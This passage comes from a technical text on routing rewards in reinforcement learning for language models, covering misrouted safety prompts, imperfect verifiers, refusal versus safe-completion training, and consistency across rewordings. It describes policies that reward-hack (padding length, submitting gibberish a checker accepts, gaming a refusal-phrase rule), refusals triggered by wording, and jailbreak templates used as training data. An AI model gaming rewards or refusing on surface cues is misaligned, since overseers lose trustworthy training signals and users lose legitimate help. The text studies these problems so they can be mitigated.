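Several recipes also add terms that depend on the response, most often to limit its length. DeepSeek-V4's specialists train with a different length penalty for each reasoning mode. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adjusts its RLHF scores for length and gives a conciseness bonus to answers of sufficient quality. These terms can reduce performance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives results for a model trained under a length constraint and reports that performance improved further without it.

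### When a prompt goes to the wrong source

Suppose a router misclassifies a dangerous chemistry question as harmless and sends it to the helpfulness source. In the earlier example, that source scored the toxic-gas recipe 0.8 and the full, safe answer 0.6, while the safety source scored the recipe 0.1 and the safe answer 0.9. The recipe now scores higher than the safe answer, so training pushes the policy towards it. The group baseline can't reveal the mistake, because every score in the group comes from the same wrong source.

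A random error would do much less harm. If the router picked the helpfulness source with probability $\varepsilon$ each time the prompt appeared, the recipe would have the higher average reward only when

$$0.2\,\varepsilon > 0.8\,(1-\varepsilon),$$

which means $\varepsilon > 0.8$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would lower the limit to one half in groups of two, since it makes every push the same size. But the router is usually a fixed classifier or a label on a dataset, so a misrouted prompt goes to the same wrong source every time.

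The damage from a misrouted prompt also depends on how the router handles similar prompts. If it routes a hundred close variants correctly, the policy may generalise from those and treat the misrouted prompt properly. An error that covers a whole class of prompts, such as every dangerous request in polite technical language, leaves the policy no correct examples to learn from.

Labels can also become wrong during training, as Wei and colleagues suspect happened when they marked questions in advance as beyond the model's knowledge.

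Prompt-only routing does make these mistakes easier to find. A developer can sample the prompts assigned to each source and check the assignments before training starts. Errors in a response-dependent router may appear only once the policy produces new kinds of responses.

### Faults outside the source's remit

A checker that compares a final answer with the known solution gives full marks to any correct response, even one that also contains dangerous advice. Responses with equal reward keep their relative odds from the reference model, so training on this reward makes the policy more dangerous only if dangerous content is more common among correct responses than among wrong ones.

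Let $q$ be the share of the reference model's responses that are correct, and let $u$ and $v$ be the shares of correct and wrong responses that are unsafe. The reference model's unsafe share is

$$q\,u + (1-q)\,v.$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimal policy becomes correct almost every time, and its unsafe share approaches $u$. With $q = 0.4$, $u = 4\%$ and $v = 1\%$, the unsafe share rises from 2.2% toward 4%. If $u$ and $v$ are swapped, it falls from 2.8% toward 1%. The share can't go past $u$ in either case, however weak the penalty. A source with graded scores sets no such limit. If it scores dangerous detail even slightly higher, dangerous answers will dominate once the penalty is weak enough.

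This calculation is consistent with *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), which finds that, under assumptions it describes as plausible, training on checkable rewards improves reasoning without degrading safety.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper that draws on other groups' experiments, reports that refusal rates often collapse after this kind of training, as models give assertive answers where they used to abstain. Several of the studies it cites found that models stay highly confident even when they are wrong. It also lists safety and privacy among the areas at risk.

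Training removes refusals for the same reason. A checker never marks a refusal correct, so $u$ is zero for refusals. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training also removed abstentions when they earned no more than a wrong answer.

The two papers could both be right, since a model might stop admitting ignorance on factual questions and still refuse harmful requests. Whether this happens depends on how far the change spreads beyond the training prompts, which the formula can't predict because it treats each prompt separately.

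Developers can reduce a blind spot by adding a check on the response. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) does this for agents that use tools. The ordinary reward is the share $c$ of required criteria that the agent meets, minus a deduction for forbidden content. If the agent causes a side effect that nobody requested, or makes a forbidden change to its environment, the reward becomes

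$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25.$$

A run that meets every criterion but causes a side effect earns 0, the same as a clean run that achieves nothing. This rule still distinguishes between failures, unlike a veto with a fixed floor. An agent that tries to reach the environment's backend or inject instructions earns −0.25, however much of the task it completed.

An added check can create an odd incentive. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents for safety with a rubric for each prompt. It subtracts 0.6 when the final response contains no reasoning, to stop the policy from satisfying the safety criteria by leaving its reasoning out. A run that never finishes gets a fixed −0.5, so a completed run with no reasoning and a rubric score below 0.1 earns less than an unfinished one. This gap may rarely matter in practice, but prompt-only routing was supposed to avoid this kind of boundary.

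### Exploiting the right source

Correct routing doesn't prevent reward hacking within a category. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes model-based rewards on open-ended tasks as often vulnerable to reward hacking. On the paper's general tasks, answers grew too long without the model learning to reason better. The remedy was to penalise long answers and require any increase in length to come with more reasoning.

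*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) found a similar problem with rubrics. After reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning and answers were much longer, and it failed about 2% more often on the rubric criteria that told it to avoid hallucination. The paper's explanation is that the model wrote more to satisfy the other criteria and made more things up in the process.

A length penalty shortened the responses but didn't solve the underlying problem. The penalty started at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and reduced the reward to zero at 16,000. Accuracy on CL-bench, the paper's main test, fell from 24.6 to 20.9, possibly because some tasks needed the longer reasoning.

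Sometimes gains in reward stop improving performance on the real goal. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) trained a model on simulated tool-use tasks, which raised its score from 48 to 56 on 500 public tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark. With further training, the model met more of each task's requirements, but its official score, which applies a threshold, stopped improving. This isn't necessarily reward hacking, because the policy may have been improving on tasks that it still couldn't complete well enough to pass.

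Errors in a checker are less serious if they don't depend on how the policy writes. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $a$ and rejects correct ones at rate $b$. A correct answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one $a$, so the difference between them is

$$1 - a - b.$$

As long as this is positive, training still favours correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for checker errors. The first adjusts the rewards so that the average update is unbiased. The second reweights the update to restore its direction, and requires only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. Both improved reasoning with artificial and real checker errors, and the second was more stable when errors were frequent.

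When a policy learns to exploit the checker, the checker's error rates change, as they did when Huang and colleagues' policy began to submit gibberish. A correction based on the original error rates can't separate the accepted gibberish from the other accepted answers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting the errors that a checker accepts. Its remedy is to audit some responses for true correctness and use the results to correct the updates. This reduced hacking and increased correctness in contextual bandits, which are simple one-step decision problems. For language models, the audits would need a held-out judge.

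### Cues in the prompt

The policy reads the same prompt as the router, so it can learn which kind of answer earns reward on each kind of prompt. Much of this is desirable, since a model should calculate carefully in mathematics and be tactful in a letter of condolence. It becomes a problem when the policy relies on a prompt feature that only coincidentally accompanied one reward source during training.

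For example, if every harmful request in the training data uses openly hostile language, a policy that refuses harmful requests and one that refuses hostile language earn the same reward. The two policies behave differently only when someone makes a harmful request politely or a harmless one angrily.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests. The model answered in full when asked for hazardous technical details in neutral wording, but refused when a request for the same details sounded slightly more suspicious. Refusal training rewards refusals according to the user's apparent intent, so whether the model refuses depends heavily on wording.

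### OpenAI's comparison of refusals and safe completions

OpenAI's alternative multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both based on the prompt and the final answer. An answer can count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for example by explaining a refusal well and suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. This gives a model that can't safely provide the requested details a better option than a bare refusal.

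To test this, OpenAI trained two models with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same data for everything else. One learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to give safe completions. Three to five people reviewed each pair of answers to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

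| Human rating | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe or borderline safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe, and OpenAI describes their scores as a match. The safe-completion model's gain in helpfulness is much clearer than any gain in safety, though it also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

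OpenAI ran a larger test on about 9,000 prompts, with another model grading the answers. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which ask for information that has both innocent and harmful uses. On malicious prompts, helpfulness among safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably mild.

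On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the overall drop in harmful answers was larger than these shares suggest. But the two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the new reward may explain only part of the difference. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

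Even the controlled pair doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because OpenAI also trained the two models on different example answers before reinforcement learning. The safe-completion examples trained the model to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives, while the older method trained it only to comply fully or refuse.

The study also compares training targets, not routers. Under both methods, a safety prompt's category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, determines which safety policy the grader applies, so the grader would still apply the wrong policy to a miscategorised prompt. Intent also remains part of the policy. If a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would otherwise provide.

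### Changing the intent while keeping the task

Real user prompts differ in topic and difficulty as well as intent, so it is hard to tell which of these a model is responding to. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates them by using several versions of the same request. Each of the benchmark's 115 sets contains harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version (805 prompts in total). GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened them, and human annotators checked the result.

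A set counts as safe only if the model answers all three main versions safely. The share of safe sets can differ a lot from average safety. If a model answers 90% of the prompts safely, its failures may affect as few as 10% of the sets or as many as 30%. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 had more safe sets.

Small changes in wording often changed the outcome. Averaged over 20 models, in 53% of sets of five wordings of the same dual-use request, every wording got a safe answer, and in 21% every wording got an unsafe one. In another 25%, some wordings got a safe answer and others didn't. The five wordings were meant to mean the same thing, so these models were responding to something other than the task and the user's intent. Some of the variation may be chance, though, because a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently.

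Uppaal and colleagues also examined how models tried to stay safe:

| Type of answer to a dual-use prompt | Share judged unsafe (%) |
|---|---|
| General discussion of the original request | 58.1 |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 18.7 |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52.1 |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones, which seems to count against OpenAI's approach of giving high-level information. But models may choose general answers for the riskiest prompts, and the grader may be stricter than OpenAI's policy, which permits broad overviews of some criminal methods. The low rate of unsafe answers among those that offered a safer version of the task is more encouraging, although prompts that are easy to redirect may also be less dangerous.

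In a further test, the researchers showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its responses, and asked whether each prompt called for an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, so they had failed to identify the risk. GPT-5.4 more often classified the request as needing limits, even though its original answer had included unsafe detail. Better prompt classification would help with the first kind of failure, but correcting the second requires a reward based on the model's response.

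Uppaal and colleagues tested finished models, most of them trained in different ways, so we can't tell from their results how much of the inconsistency came from prompt-only routing. The prompts are also synthetic, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the grader and one of the models tested. Uppaal and colleagues advise caution about small differences between models.

### Training on several versions of the same request

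Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, studied this inconsistency during training, routing rewards by the prompt's format. They rewrote each safety problem in several ways. Some versions used strict formats, such as multiple choice, that a program could check. Others were open-ended and used common jailbreak templates, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. A frozen 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged answers to the open-ended versions. The training data also included moral dilemmas and mathematics.

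Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), treats the checkable versions as anchors. If $\bar r_{\text{anchor}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{open}}$ are the average rewards on the two kinds of prompt, AIR adds the penalty

$$\big(\bar r_{\text{anchor}} - \bar r_{\text{open}}\big)^2$$

and blocks its gradient through the anchor term. Training can then reduce the gap only by changing the open-ended answers. When the open-ended reward is lower than the anchor's, AIR strengthens the push towards high-scoring answers. When it is higher, which may indicate reward hacking, AIR pushes against them.

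V-REx, a symmetric version of the penalty, has no such block, so it can also reduce the gap by making the model worse at the checkable problems. All three methods below used the same training prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged the open-ended answers in the final test. The group columns give the share of safety problems on which the model got every version right.

| Training method | Familiar kinds of prompt: single prompts (%) | Familiar: whole groups (%) | New kinds of prompt: single prompts (%) | New: whole groups (%) |
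|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.9 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82.2 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 60.8 |

A model trained with ordinary GRPO looked almost perfect on single prompts of a familiar kind, but it handled every version of a problem correctly only 14% of the time when another model and procedure had written the prompts. AIR raised this to 61%. The percentages fit a test set of 102 problems, so the gain would be from 14 problems to 62, too large to be chance variation in the test set. AIR also raised the group score on new moral dilemmas from 14.7% to 47.8%, but it made almost no difference on familiar mathematics problems, where a program can check most versions.

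Under prompt-only routing, offsets between sources cancel. AIR loses this advantage because it compares average rewards across prompts with different sources, so the program's scores and the judge's scores must be on comparable scales. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.0008, so the large effect is somewhat surprising.

These results don't prove that routing by format caused GRPO's inconsistency, because Wang and colleagues trained no model with a single reward source for all formats, and such a model might also have struggled with unfamiliar prompts. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. They kept the exact checks on the anchor prompts but replaced the judge on open-ended prompts with a rule that gave full marks to any answer containing a refusal phrase, such as an apology. GRPO soon earned nearly the maximum reward, but an independent judge found that the policy had not learned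 to answer safely, so the exact checks on anchor prompts had not protected it from the bad reward on open-ended ones.

With AIR, the policy also earned nearly the maximum reward from the faulty rule, but the independent judge rated its answers much better. The penalty can't explain this directly, since it compares only average rewards, which don't show which apologetic answers are safe. Wang and colleagues argue that AIR makes the model treat different versions of a problem as the same problem. In the main experiment, the model's internal representations of the versions were closer together, with an average distance from their centre of 71.5, compared with 86.5 under GRPO.
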